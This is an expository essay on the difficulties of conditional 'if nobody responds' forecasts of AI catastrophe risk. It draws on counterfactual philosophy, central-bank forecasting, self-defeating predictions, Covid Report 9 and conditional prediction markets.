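In the bottom row, every warning brings a response, so the condition in P(Y | W, no R) has probability zero and the forecast is undefined. If high danger also always produced a warning, P(Y | no R) would fall to zero, because every highly dangerous system would bring a response.

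A long deadline can produce the same result by accident. A catastrophe in 2027 that killed a million people would almost certainly lead to new safeguards before the end of 2030. Read literally, "the risk by 2030 if nobody adds a safeguard before 2031" leaves out nearly all the early catastrophes, because the response to each would break the condition. The wording needs to rule out only safeguards added before the catastrophe. Another option is to settle the condition before the outcome can occur, for example by asking about catastrophes in 2028–2030 if no safeguard arrives by the end of 2027. As dynomight points out about a similar device, this stops the outcome from causing the condition but does nothing about hidden causes that the two share.

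The interventional reading is defined even when a response is certain, which is why Boeken and colleagues adopt it. But do(no R) requires a causal model that specifies which fact changes and when.

Philosophers have studied this problem under the name of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts two sentences about John F. Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald apparently acted alone. When we judge the first sentence, we keep what we know about the outcome and revise our view of how it came about, whereas for the second we imagine a past event had been different and work out what would have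 followed.

The same contrast applies to a government that reliably responds to warnings. It is reasonable to say both "if the government didn't respond, there was probably nothing to worry about" and "if the government hadn't responded, there would probably have been a disaster". A survey question about the future, such as "what is the risk if governments do not respond?", could mean either.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of the second kind of sentence. Roughly, "if A were the case, C would be" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on what counts as similar. Suppose there has been a serious AI accident and a law has followed. In one world without the law, the accident never happened. In another, the accident happened but the law failed by two votes. The model puts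 the risk at 4.3% in the first world and 38.7% in the second.

Lewis preferred worlds that match ours perfectly for as long as possible and then diverge through a small local change. That favors the second world, in which the accident still happens but the vote goes the other way. His rule also handles a case that everyday judgments of similarity get wrong. If Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, the world most like ours overall would be one where the signal failed in the wire, yet nobody thinks this shows that pressing the button would have been safe. Likewise, a forecaster asked about a world without safeguards shouldn't invent a lucky break to keep 2030 looking familiar.

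A forecaster who assumes the vote fails must still decide which other facts to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Goodman's problem, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. When we say that a match would have lit if struck, we keep the facts that it was dry and that there was oxygen, but drop the fact that it stayed unlit. Goodman found no way to say which facts to keep without relying on other counterfactuals. With AI, the forecast depends a good deal on when the imagined change happens. Companies that expect a law in 2027 may spend 2026 preparing for it. Those preparations would still be in place if the law failed at the last moment, but many of them would never have happened if everyone had known since 2025 that no law was coming.

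### Sudden and cumulative harms

Some harms are over before anyone can respond. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus and gave no earlier sign that it could, the assumption that nobody responds in time would describe an ordinary future. We can model such a case by setting the chance of a warning to 0.1 whether the danger is high or low. The observational and interventional figures are then both 15%, and the all-things-considered forecast is slightly lower, at 12.8%. But if even a sudden attack followed a series of near misses, people would have had time to act on those, and the gap between the readings would return.

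Other harms build up in public view. Mass unemployment caused by AI would take years to develop, and workers, voters and newspapers would notice it long before it became catastrophic. Suppose this harm needs five years of visible damage, and each year brings a 60% chance of a response if none has come yet. The chance that all five years pass without a response is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The observational forecast would then describe only that 1% of futures. Those futures would be unusual, perhaps with a government paralyzed by war or controlled by the companies that profit, so the forecast would partly reflect the effects of those conditions.

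The interventional version avoids this selection, but the forecaster has to imagine an otherwise normal democracy in which unemployment rises for five years and nobody does anything about AI. The Delphi condition is a little easier to imagine because it excludes only AI-specific measures and so permits higher unemployment benefits. A shorter period would help more. The first year has a 40% chance of passing without a response in this example, so "the damage after one year if nobody responds" describes a world that could easily occur. Forecasters could then estimate how much worse the second year would be, given the first, and readers could see at what point the assumption becomes far-fetched.

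### Central banks and the constant interest rate

Central banks have long made forecasts of this kind. They raise interest rates when inflation is too high and lower them when it is too low, so an inflation forecast that assumes a constant interest rate leaves out their usual response.

The Swiss National Bank's *Monetary policy assessment of 18 June 2026* (2026) puts average inflation at 0.6% in 2026 and 2027 and 0.7% in 2028, assuming that the bank's policy rate stays at 0% throughout. The bank also promises to adjust its policy if necessary. This is consistent with the forecast because the predicted inflation lies within the range that the bank counts as price stability, so it has no reason to change the rate. A forecast of 6% inflation would have been much harder to reconcile with a constant rate, since the bank would have raised the rate long before 2028. Similarly, the assumption of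 no response in a business-as-usual forecast about AI becomes less plausible as the predicted danger grows.

A deeper problem is that a constant interest rate may not determine inflation. Galí (2011), in *Are central banks' projections meaningful?*, considers models in which people's decisions depend on what they expect. Critics had objected that a fixed interest rate path in such models can be compatible with more than one equilibrium, meaning more than one consistent combination of prices, spending and expectations. Galí describes three ways of building a projection that avoid this objection, but they produce different forecasts of inflation and output from the same interest rate path. He takes this as a reason to question such projections.

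Suppose a central bank holds its interest rate at 2% for three years. If businesses think the pause is temporary and the bank still intends to control inflation, they might expect inflation of 2%, which makes the cost of borrowing zero after inflation. If they decide the bank has given up on controlling inflation, they might expect 4%. Borrowing then costs −2% after inflation, so they borrow and spend more, which pushes prices up and helps confirm their expectation. An observer who saw only the interest rate could not tell which inflation rate businesses expected.

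Assuming that institutions stay unchanged leaves the same gap in AI forecasts. If no government passes an AI law for five years, the risk still depends on what AI companies believe governments would do. Companies might believe that governments are watching and would legislate after the first serious accident, which gives them a reason to be careful. Or they might believe that governments have lost interest, and race each other to release new systems. Forecasters who assume unchanged institutions therefore also need to say what companies and the public believe about those institutions.

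Other central banks use different assumptions. Witmer and Jain (2026) report in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of Australia base their projections on the interest rates that financial markets expect. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden use a rate path that responds to the economy in their forecasts, and publish varying amounts of detail about that path. The second approach is close to an all-things-considered forecast because it includes the central bank's expected response.

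In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out a drawback of basing projections on the interest rates that markets expect. If the bank's policymakers expect to set different rates, the projection they publish may not be their best forecast of the economy. Witmer and Jain note that such a projection can still be informative. If it shows inflation still above target at the end, readers can infer that the bank will probably need higher rates than markets expect. A high business-as-usual estimate of AI risk can likewise be a sign that existing practice is inadequate, even if nobody believes that practice will continue.

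Readers may also forget the condition. According to Witmer and Jain, some observers during the pandemic treated the Bank of Canada's commitment to keep rates low as unconditional and did not expect rates to rise when inflation accelerated.

### Modest interventions

A partial solution is to assume that institutions depart only slightly from their normal behavior. Leeper and Zha (2003) developed this idea in *Modest policy interventions* in reply to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models fitted to past data can fail when policy changes, because people notice the change and behave differently. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about the kind of policy they are living under. People will then go on behaving much as they did, so a forecaster can use a model fitted to past data. Leeper and Zha (1999) described their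 subject as the economics of "business as usual" in the abstract of an earlier version.

In their theoretical example, the money supply grows by about 3% a year under one policy regime and about 13% under another. People cannot see which regime they are in and have to infer it from money growth. At the start, they are 98% sure they are in the low-growth regime. The central bank then expands the money supply faster than usual. Leeper and Zha separate two effects of this expansion. The direct effect is what would follow if people's beliefs about the regime never changed. The expectations-formation effect is the extra change that comes from people revising those beliefs.

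They compared two expansions of the same total size. The first was a small monetary push every month for four years, each well within the normal range. People's confidence in the low-growth regime fell from 98% to 4%, and this change in beliefs lowered output by nearly 4%, enough to cancel the boom that a fixed-regime model would have predicted. The second packed the whole expansion into the first four months, with each month's push 12 times as large. People quickly decided that the regime had changed, but returned to their earlier view once the pushes stopped. After four years, the effect of shifting beliefs on output was only about a twentieth as large as in the first case, so the persistence of the pushes mattered more than their size.

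An unanswered warning about AI can shift beliefs in a similar way. Suppose companies are 98% sure that governments are active, meaning that they respond to 90% of warnings, and give a 2% chance that governments are passive and respond to only 10%. Bayes' rule gives the companies' belief after each warning that goes unanswered:

| Unanswered warnings in a row | Belief that governments are passive |
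|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 94% |

Forecasters who assume one missed regulatory response can reasonably expect companies to behave normally. After a third missed response, companies would have good reason to think they no longer faced any threat of regulation, so a forecast based on their earlier behavior would probably be wrong. This is a particular problem for cumulative harms, which produce repeated warnings.

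Leeper and Zha also propose a test that does not require knowing what people believe. It divides the direct effect of an intervention by the standard deviation of such effects in the past. A result near two or more suggests that the intervention may be too unusual for the model. When they applied the test to a model of the US economy fitted to monthly data from 1959 to 1998, many of the policy changes routinely considered by the Federal Reserve passed. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, later argued that simulations of promises about future interest rates should also pass the test, and showed how to constrain them so that they do.

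The test can raise false alarms. It flagged the four-month expansion because of its large direct effect on prices, even though beliefs had recovered by the end. As Leeper and Zha acknowledge, it can also miss real problems if people were unsure about the regime to begin with. This limitation is serious for AI because many of the rules are new and companies have little experience of how governments will enforce them. There is also nothing like 40 years of monthly data on how governments respond to AI accidents, so nobody can say with much confidence what a normal departure would be.

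Limiting the analysis to modest policy changes doesn't remove the selection problem in the four-variable model either. Leeper and Zha study policy changes that are unrelated to the other shocks hitting the economy. To do the same for AI, a forecaster would have to specify a reason for inaction that is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, such as an election that interrupts a bill. "The risk over the next year if an election delays the bill" is a much narrower question than "the risk by 2030 if nobody does anything", but two forecasters answering it could picture the same world.

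## When the forecast itself provokes the response

A forecast can alarm people as much as an accident can. If researchers publish a high risk of catastrophe, a government may act on it, and the action may then make the number wrong. Such forecasts are self-defeating. Traffic reports can have the same effect, since drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that this effect makes it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone.

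The argument rests on an endless regress. A forecaster who adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reaction to it must then allow for their reaction to the adjusted forecast, and so on. Whether these adjustments ever converge on a final forecast depends on how people react.

### A smooth reaction and a threshold

Let p be the published probability of a catastrophe and q the true probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is right if q = p. Suppose people become steadily more careful as the published risk rises, so that

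q = 0.4 − 0.5p

Publishing 40% brings the true risk down to 20%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the true risk is 30%, and publishing 30% makes it 25%. Each correction halves the remaining distance to the fixed point, the solution of p = 0.4 − 0.5p, which is 0.4 / 1.5, or about 27%. Publishing 27% still changes people's behavior, but the resulting risk matches the forecast.

Suppose the government ignores any forecast below 20% and regulates if the forecast is 20% or higher. The risk is 40% if it does nothing and 5% if it regulates. Any forecast below 20% is then too low, because the risk will be 40%, and any forecast of 20% or higher is too high, because the risk will be 5%. Even a forecaster who understood AI and the government perfectly could not publish a correct number.

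### What continuity does

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices. Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate or toward the underdog. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome by as little as you like.

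For a single probability, the proof uses only the gap q − p. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because q is a probability, and at p = 1 it cannot be positive. If q varies continuously with p, the gap must be zero at some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is right. In the threshold example, the gap jumps from almost +20 percentage points just below p = 20% to −15 points at 20%, and it is never zero.

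Sources disagree about how often real reactions jump. The sociologist Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behavior that the theorem rarely applies, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* thinks the impossible cases are mostly contrived, like a friend who runs a half marathon at whatever pace will prove your forecast wrong.

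A law either passes or fails, so a jump is realistic for AI, but forecasters seldom know exactly where the jump occurs. If the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, the chance of regulation rises steadily as the forecast moves through that range, and a forecast of about 21% is self-consistent. That forecast is correct given what the forecaster knows, even though the risk will be either 40% or 5% once the government has decided.

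A correct forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If readers in the smooth example react only half as strongly, q = 0.4 − 0.25p and the right number is 32% instead of 27%. Trial and error can also fail if the reaction is stronger. With q = 1 − 1.5p (and zero once p passes two-thirds), the right number is 40%, but a forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps revising the forecast to match the reaction would publish 25%, then 62.5%, then 6%, and end up alternating between zero and 100%.

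*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can handle jumps by randomizing. In the threshold example, a forecaster could publish 19.9% three times in seven and 20% four times in seven. Over many such occasions, the forecasts would average about 20%, and so would the true risk (3/7 × 40% + 4/7 × 5% = 20%). The forecasts would be accurate on average, though each one would be badly wrong.

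Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts of this kind are often undesirable. In the example, a forecaster who always published 20% would be wrong by 15 points each time but would keep the risk at 5%, a quarter of the risk under the accurate method. In the smooth example, publishing 70% would cut the true risk to 5%, while publishing the accurate 27% would leave it at 27%. Forecasters who care about the outcome therefore have a motive to exaggerate the risk.

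### How conditional forecasts escape

The forecaster in the threshold example can avoid the problem by publishing two probabilities, 40% if the government does not respond and 5% if it does. The forecast may still determine whether the government responds, but it does not change the risk in either case, so both numbers remain correct.

The same pair of forecasts can also fit the smooth example. If a response always cuts the risk from 40% to 5%, the formula q = 0.4 − 0.5p implies that the chance of a response is p / 0.7, for forecasts p up to 70%. At the fixed point this chance is 38%, so the overall risk is 0.62 × 40% + 0.38 × 5%, which is 27%, as before. The forecaster has to know how the government reacts to forecasts to give the single forecast, but not to give the pair, which requires only a view of how dangerous AI is with and without the response.

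Boeken and colleagues prove how far this solution extends. Write F for the forecast, R for whether there is a response and Y for the outcome, as before, and let G be a diagram with arrows showing which of these (and any other variables) can influence which. Their Theorem 1 states that a correct conditional forecast exists in every causal model that fits the diagram if and only if

Y ⊥ F | R in G

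This means that R blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. It is equivalent to requiring, in all those models, that

P(Y | R, do(F)) = P(Y | R)

In words, once we know whether there was a response, publishing a different forecast would make no further difference to the risk.

One half of the proof covers the case where the forecast cannot change the risk in either branch, so the forecaster only has to report the two risks. For the other half, Boeken and colleagues suppose that some path bypasses R and construct a model in which every forecast fails. With the numbers used here, the risk could be 5% in both branches if the forecaster gives 40% for either, and 40% in both branches otherwise. The threshold problem therefore recurs within the conditional forecast.

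An open path therefore removes the guarantee, but a correct forecast may still be possible. Suppose the risk without a response were 0.4 − 0.05p, where p is the forecast for that branch. Publishing 38% would then be correct, and a forecaster who ignored the effect and published 40% would be off by only two points.

The theorem also assumes that no hidden cause influences both the response and the outcome. Without that assumption, an alarming forecast could lower the observational conditional just by making governments more alert. Boeken and colleagues also find that ordinary scoring rules can reward misreporting, so even when a correct forecast exists, it may not score best.

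### Paths that "no new law" leaves open

Business-as-usual questions about AI often rule out only some of the possible reactions to the forecast. One such question is "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2030 if no government passes a new AI law?" A frightening answer might lead companies to delay their models, insurers to demand more testing before they cover a developer, or people to stop using AI for risky tasks. Any of these reactions could change the outcome without breaking the condition.

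Suppose a forecaster publishes the risk if no law passes. If the figure is below 20%, companies and insurers ignore it, and the true risk is 40%. If it is 20% or higher, they delay releases, which cuts the risk to 15%. No published figure would then be correct. The forecaster could split the no-law case in two and publish 40% for no voluntary measures and 15% for voluntary measures. But each additional split makes any particular case less likely to occur, and forecasters have to list the possible reactions in advance.

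| Condition | Reactions that can still change the outcome |
|---|---|
| No new AI law | Voluntary delays, insurers' demands, public caution |
| No additional AI-specific mitigations by organizations or governments (the Delphi condition) | Public caution, general measures such as better cybersecurity |
| Nobody changes their behavior | None |

The Delphi condition rules out many more responses than "no new law" does, because it applies to organizations, including companies and insurers. Shah's condition rules out very few, since it excluded only additional work by longtermists. The condition in the last row rules out every response, but it describes a world that will almost certainly never exist.

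Open paths can also raise the risk. A forecast that dangerous AI is close could persuade a company that its rivals are about to build it, leading the company to hurry and cut safety tests. Palacio-Vera models people who behave this way as "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. When nearly everyone in a group is a tracker, forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, as when a rumor that a bank will fail starts a run on it.

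How much this matters depends on who reads the forecast. One expert's anonymous answer in a survey of 272 people is unlikely to influence anyone outside the survey. But a published average that newspapers report and ministers quote could have an effect, and the experts would have to anticipate that effect when they answered.

### Imperial College's Report 9

The clearest real example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The projections came from a simulation of individual people in households, schools and workplaces, which assumed that each infected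 person would infect 2.4 others at first and that 0.9% of those infected would die. In the simulation, 81% of the population would catch the virus if behavior did not change.

The condition was similar to the one in the last row of the table. It excluded both government measures and spontaneous changes in behavior, so a frightening forecast had almost no way to alter the outcome under that condition. Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of both "unlikely" in the sentence that introduced the scenario. Earlier in the report, they wrote that people would very probably change their behavior even if governments required nothing.

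They also modeled responses. Isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others might halve the number of deaths. In some scenarios with much stricter measures, which the government would switch on whenever cases rose, deaths in Great Britain stayed below 20,000, as National Review pointed out.

The British government issued advisory restrictions on the day the report appeared and imposed a lockdown a week later. On 25 March, Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told Parliament that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. TheBlaze's *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK* presented this as an admission that he "was off". The Daily Signal's *Failures of an Influential COVID-19 Model Used to Justify Lockdowns* listed the 500,000 deaths among the model's forecasts. According to The Washington Times (2020),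 Ferguson replied that the 500,000 figure had not changed and applied only if nobody took steps against the virus. The Scottish fact-checking service The Ferret later judged it misleading to call 500,000 his prediction.

The two numbers were compatible, because one was a business-as-usual forecast and the other allowed for the lockdown. The second was much less accurate than its critics expected at the time. The UK recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). That total covers several waves and periods of looser restrictions, but it is still more than ten times the number Ferguson gave Parliament. The total is little help in judging the 510,000 forecast, because the UK had lockdowns and later vaccines.

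Critics looked for a fairer test in Sweden, which did not lock down. The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* compares about 13,000 Swedish deaths in the first year with the 96,000 that Uppsala University's adaptation of the Imperial model projected. This is good evidence against using such projections to show what happens without a lockdown, but weaker evidence against the do-nothing scenario, because people can stay at home without a lockdown, and Ferguson and colleagues had expected them to.

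A writer in The Spectator Australia made the opposite complaint, that the do-nothing scenario "could never possibly obtain" and the forecast of 510,000 deaths was therefore a fantasy. An impossible scenario can still be useful for measuring how dangerous the virus was before anyone reacted, but it was the wrong baseline for judging a lockdown. A minister needed to know how many people would die if the government did nothing and the public took its own precautions. Subtracting deaths under lockdown from 510,000 credits the lockdown with the lives those precautions would have saved. AI forecasters also have to choose between ruling out every reaction and ruling out only the government's. Ruling out every reaction gives a well-defined number, but it is the wrong baseline for judging a government's policy, because the government doesn't control how everyone else reacts.

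In *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, epidemic modelers defend projections like this one as explicit worst cases. They add that behavior, predictions and the epidemic "co-evolve", so a dire prediction can itself reduce infections. They accept that modelers could be asked to state plainly that the worst case will not happen. Ferguson and colleagues came close to this with the word "unlikely", but many readers missed it.

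### Sleepwalk bias

The researcher Stefan Schubert described the confusion behind these headlines four years before the pandemic, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He distinguishes predictions, which are what the forecaster would bet on, from warnings, which are about what will happen unless people act. In this report's terms, a prediction is an all-things-considered forecast and a warning is a business-as-usual forecast. Schubert thinks people often switch between the two without noticing.

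Schubert argues that this contributes to a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and fears that the Y2K bug would cripple computers at the start of 2000. A simpler cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. If he is right, people who worry about existential risk may be too pessimistic.

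Schubert also explains why a forecaster might deliberately blur the distinction. People expect somebody to act, so they can easily dismiss the warning that "there will be a disaster if nobody acts." "There will probably be a disaster" is more alarming, and so more likely to provoke the action that prevents the disaster. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists are tempted to blur the distinction for this reason. They tend to sound more cautious in papers than in the popular media, perhaps because they fear that a forecast that allowed for new climate policies would weaken support for those policies.

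Commenters replied with disasters that people failed to prevent. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, and diplomats did not prevent the war. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left partly empty. Traders before the 2008 financial crisis assumed that the authorities had the economy under control. Another commenter cited climate change, which is happening despite decades of warnings.

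Schubert answered that he had never claimed that societies always react in time, only that people expect them to fail more often than they do. Neither a list of disasters nor a list of averted disasters can settle whether that is true. One commenter noted that a proper test needs a representative sample of warnings. It would also need the forecasters' expectations. Suppose forecasters gave each of 40 warnings a 50% chance of a timely response. If 30 timely responses followed, the forecasters were too pessimistic about people, and if only 10 followed, they were too optimistic. Nobody in the exchange had such data, so sleepwalk bias remains a plausible hypothesis.

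After reading the comments, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, people can't tell whether it is coming, voters have more immediate concerns, rivals are in conflict or leave the work to each other, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. He named advanced AI as a possible example of a disaster people can't tell is coming. Competition between AI companies and between states fits the condition about rivals, and sudden gains in capability would fit the one about speed. So even if people generally underestimate responses, forecasters should be cautious about applying the same correction to AI.

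Responses can also come late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry cited modeling in which a lockdown on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than the real one, led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. In February 2020, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that Britain would respond and still badly underestimated the deaths by assuming that the response would come in time.

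## How conditional prediction markets price a world without a response

A conditional prediction market lets people trade bets that are called off, with stakes returned, if a stated condition isn't met. The price serves as the forecast. In February 2020, for example, someone could have bet on the number of Covid deaths in Britain if the government did nothing before April, without having to predict when it would respond. Hanson's *Policy Markets* (1996) recommends such markets for policy advice because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it, whereas pundits lose no money when they are wrong.

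### Four securities and one trade

Hanson builds the market from four securities, each of which pays $1 in one of four possible futures. His example combined Bill Clinton's re-election with a war. For AI, the futures combine a response with a disaster. If traders agree with the forecaster who sorted 1,000 futures into groups of 40, 160, 40 and 760, the prices are:

| Pays $1 if there is | Price |
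|---|---|
| No response and a disaster | $0.04 |
| No response and no disaster | $0.16 |
| A response and a disaster | $0.04 |
| A response and no disaster | $0.76 |

Exactly one of the four securities will pay $1, so a bank can sell a full set for $1 without risk, and the prices must add up to $1. The conditional price of a disaster is the price of the first security divided by the combined price of the first two, 0.04 / 0.20 = 20%.

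Suppose a trader thinks the risk without a response is 30% and wants to stake $20. The trader buys 20 full sets and keeps the 40 securities that depend on a response, which will return exactly $20 if one happens. The trader then sells the 20 securities for "no response and no disaster" at $0.16 each and spends the $3.20 on 80 more for "no response and a disaster", making 100 in all. There are three possible results:

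- If there is no response and a disaster, the trader receives $100, a profit of $80.
- If there is no response and no disaster, the trader loses the $20.
- If there is a response, the trader gets the $20 back.

This is the same as 100 called-off bets at $0.20 each. If the bets stand, the trader expects to make 0.3 × $80 − 0.7 × $20 = $10. They have a 20% chance of standing, so the expected profit is $2. Purchases like this push the conditional price up until traders no longer expect a profit.

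### Conditional questions about AI

Some of Metaculus' conditional pairs, which involve no securities or stakes, are about AI. In a July 2025 copy of one pair, Metaculus showed a 30% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines matched human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they did not. This pair forecasts the response, restricting computing capacity, conditional on whether the possible danger, human-level AI, has arrived.

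Manifold is a play-money platform where anyone can create a market. If a market's condition fails, the market can resolve "N/A", which cancels the trades. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders bet on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, under eight conditions adapted from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In May 2026, the probability was 66% if an AI catastrophe before 2050 met with an insufficient response, and 4% if the response was not insufficient. Only two traders had produced these figures, so they are more useful as an example of the format than as a measure of the risk. Some AI conditionals draw more forecasters. In June 2026, a Metaculus question with 329 forecasters stood at 30% on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity.

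Manifold traders also put the chance of near-extinction at 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if nobody does. The more natural reading of this gap is that a shutdown would reveal that dangerous systems exist, not that leaving them running would be safer.

### Decision selection bias

Decision selection bias is the difference between what a conditional price shows and what a decision would cause. It arises when information not yet in the price influences the decision. Because trades are refunded if there is a response, a rational trader considers only the futures without one and prices the observational conditional. In the four-variable example, the price of a disaster without a response would therefore settle at 6.0%, although blocking the response would make the risk 15%.

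AI forecasters produce the same gap when asked a conditional question. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasting systems, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage, both if the US passed a legislative pause on training frontier models before the end of 2026 and if it did not. The model gave 62% with the pause and 8% without it. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and reasoned that a political shock would have to come first, probably one that also involved serious damage. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to a question that is no use to a policymaker.

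The bias can arise even if no one has secret information when trading begins. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines seven equally likely futures in which a hostile foreign leader may or may not lose power before a US election. The leader survives in four of them and launches a nuclear attack in two of those four, whoever wins. Candidate A wins in two of the four futures where the leader survives and one of the three where he falls. An attack occurs in one of A's three victories and one of B's four, so market prices would be 33% and 25%. Voters would think B was safer, although installing either candidate by force would give the same risk of two in seven, or 29%. Everyone in the example knows these figures, and the bias comes from whether the leader loses power, which is settled after people trade and before the election.

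*Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999) had described a similar problem in a slide titled "Trouble: More-Informed Decider", about a board that knows more than the stock market about whether to fire its chief executive. A simplified version uses two equally likely cases. If the company is weak, its shares will be worth $100 under the current executive and $110 under a new one. If it is strong, they will be worth $150 and $145. Investors don't know which case is true, so they estimate that a change would raise the average value from $125 to $127.50. The board does know, and will make a change only if the company is weak. Bets on the share price after a change therefore count only in the weak case and trade at $110, while bets on the price without a change trade at $150. These prices make a change appear to lower the share price by $40, although it would raise it by $2.50 on average.

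In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls this a worst case. He draws many other patterns of correlation between the two share values and concludes that the problem is rare overall. That is somewhat reassuring for a board, which only needs to know which option is better. But someone who wants a business-as-usual forecast needs to know the size of the risk, and a price can be far too low even when it ranks the options correctly.

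### Hanson's remedies

The 2006 chapter *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* proposed two remedies. People with access to the decision-makers' information should be allowed to trade, so that the price includes what they know. Decision-makers should also announce the timing of the decision just before they make it, so that traders need not worry about later information. Hanson has since added that the price should come from a short, known period, and that the organizers should pay more for information just before that period, to draw out anything traders might be holding back.

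Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) wrote that early versions of these ideas sounded politically difficult to carry out. Existing market rules can also forbid them. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a 2026 market listing, bars anyone with material nonpublic information from trading. This keeps trading fair for outsiders but excludes the employees whose knowledge Hanson wants in the price.

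Timing is a bigger obstacle for AI. A trader who bets in 2026 on the risk by 2030 "if no government responds" must set a price without knowing about the years of accidents, test results and political debate that governments will see before deciding whether to act. A short announcement period cannot remove the bias, because the condition covers many possible decisions over four years.

### Does it help to put the market in charge?

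Hanson also proposed a more ambitious use of these markets, which he calls futarchy. Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices indicated would raise it. In principle, this removes the better-informed decision-maker, since prices determine the policy. *Futarchy’s fundamental flaw* (2025), by dynomight, argues that the bias remains.

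Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is then worth $0.40 to you. Now suppose the seller will scan the coin to compute its true chance of heads, then cancel the bet and refund you unless that chance is above 50%. If you think the true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the contract is worth $0.60, because the bet will stand only if the true chance is 60%. A market can act as a less accurate scanner. If the bet stands only when the final price is above $0.50, a high final price is evidence that other traders have information favoring heads. You should therefore bid more than $0.40, though probably less than you would with a perfect scanner.

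dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this. The payout may depend in any way on the price someone paid, the final price and the outcome, as long as the market refunds everyone when the final price falls below a set level. Take two traders who agree about everything that happens when the bets stand, and disagree only about what would have happened in the futures where the organizer cancels them. They expect the same return from every possible contract, so they bid the same amount.

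The same reasoning applies to a refund triggered by a response to AI. Suppose two traders both expect a response with probability 80%, and both put the risk of disaster at 20% in the futures without one. In the futures with a response, one thinks that blocking it would have led to disaster 50% of the time, and the other thinks 5%. Their estimates of the risk with every response blocked are therefore 44% and 8%. Both would still pay $0.20 for the called-off bet, and no other payout could reveal the disagreement.

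Hanson replied in the comments that market estimates converge to whichever conditional probability is most profitable, and that decisions should use the same one. dynomight asked whether he meant that prices converge to the interventional conditional in general. Hanson answered that trades and decisions should use the same kind of conditional, but he would not say which kind. dynomight does not think the flaw makes conditional markets worthless. He wants more of them, treated with the caution that people apply to observational statistics.

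### The two-coin market

In 2025 Bolton Bailey turned another of dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders could buy contracts on either coin. Twenty-four hours before trading closed, the organizer would reveal which kind of coin B was. After the close, the organizer would flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it landed heads, and refund everyone who had bet on the other coin.

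Before the reveal, traders bid the price of coin B far above that of coin A, although everyone knew that A was slightly more likely to land heads. If B proved to be always heads, its price would rise to $1 and its holders would win. If it proved to be always tails, its price would collapse, the organizer would flip A, and B's holders would get their money back. B's contract was therefore worth almost $1, because its holders would either win or recover their stake.

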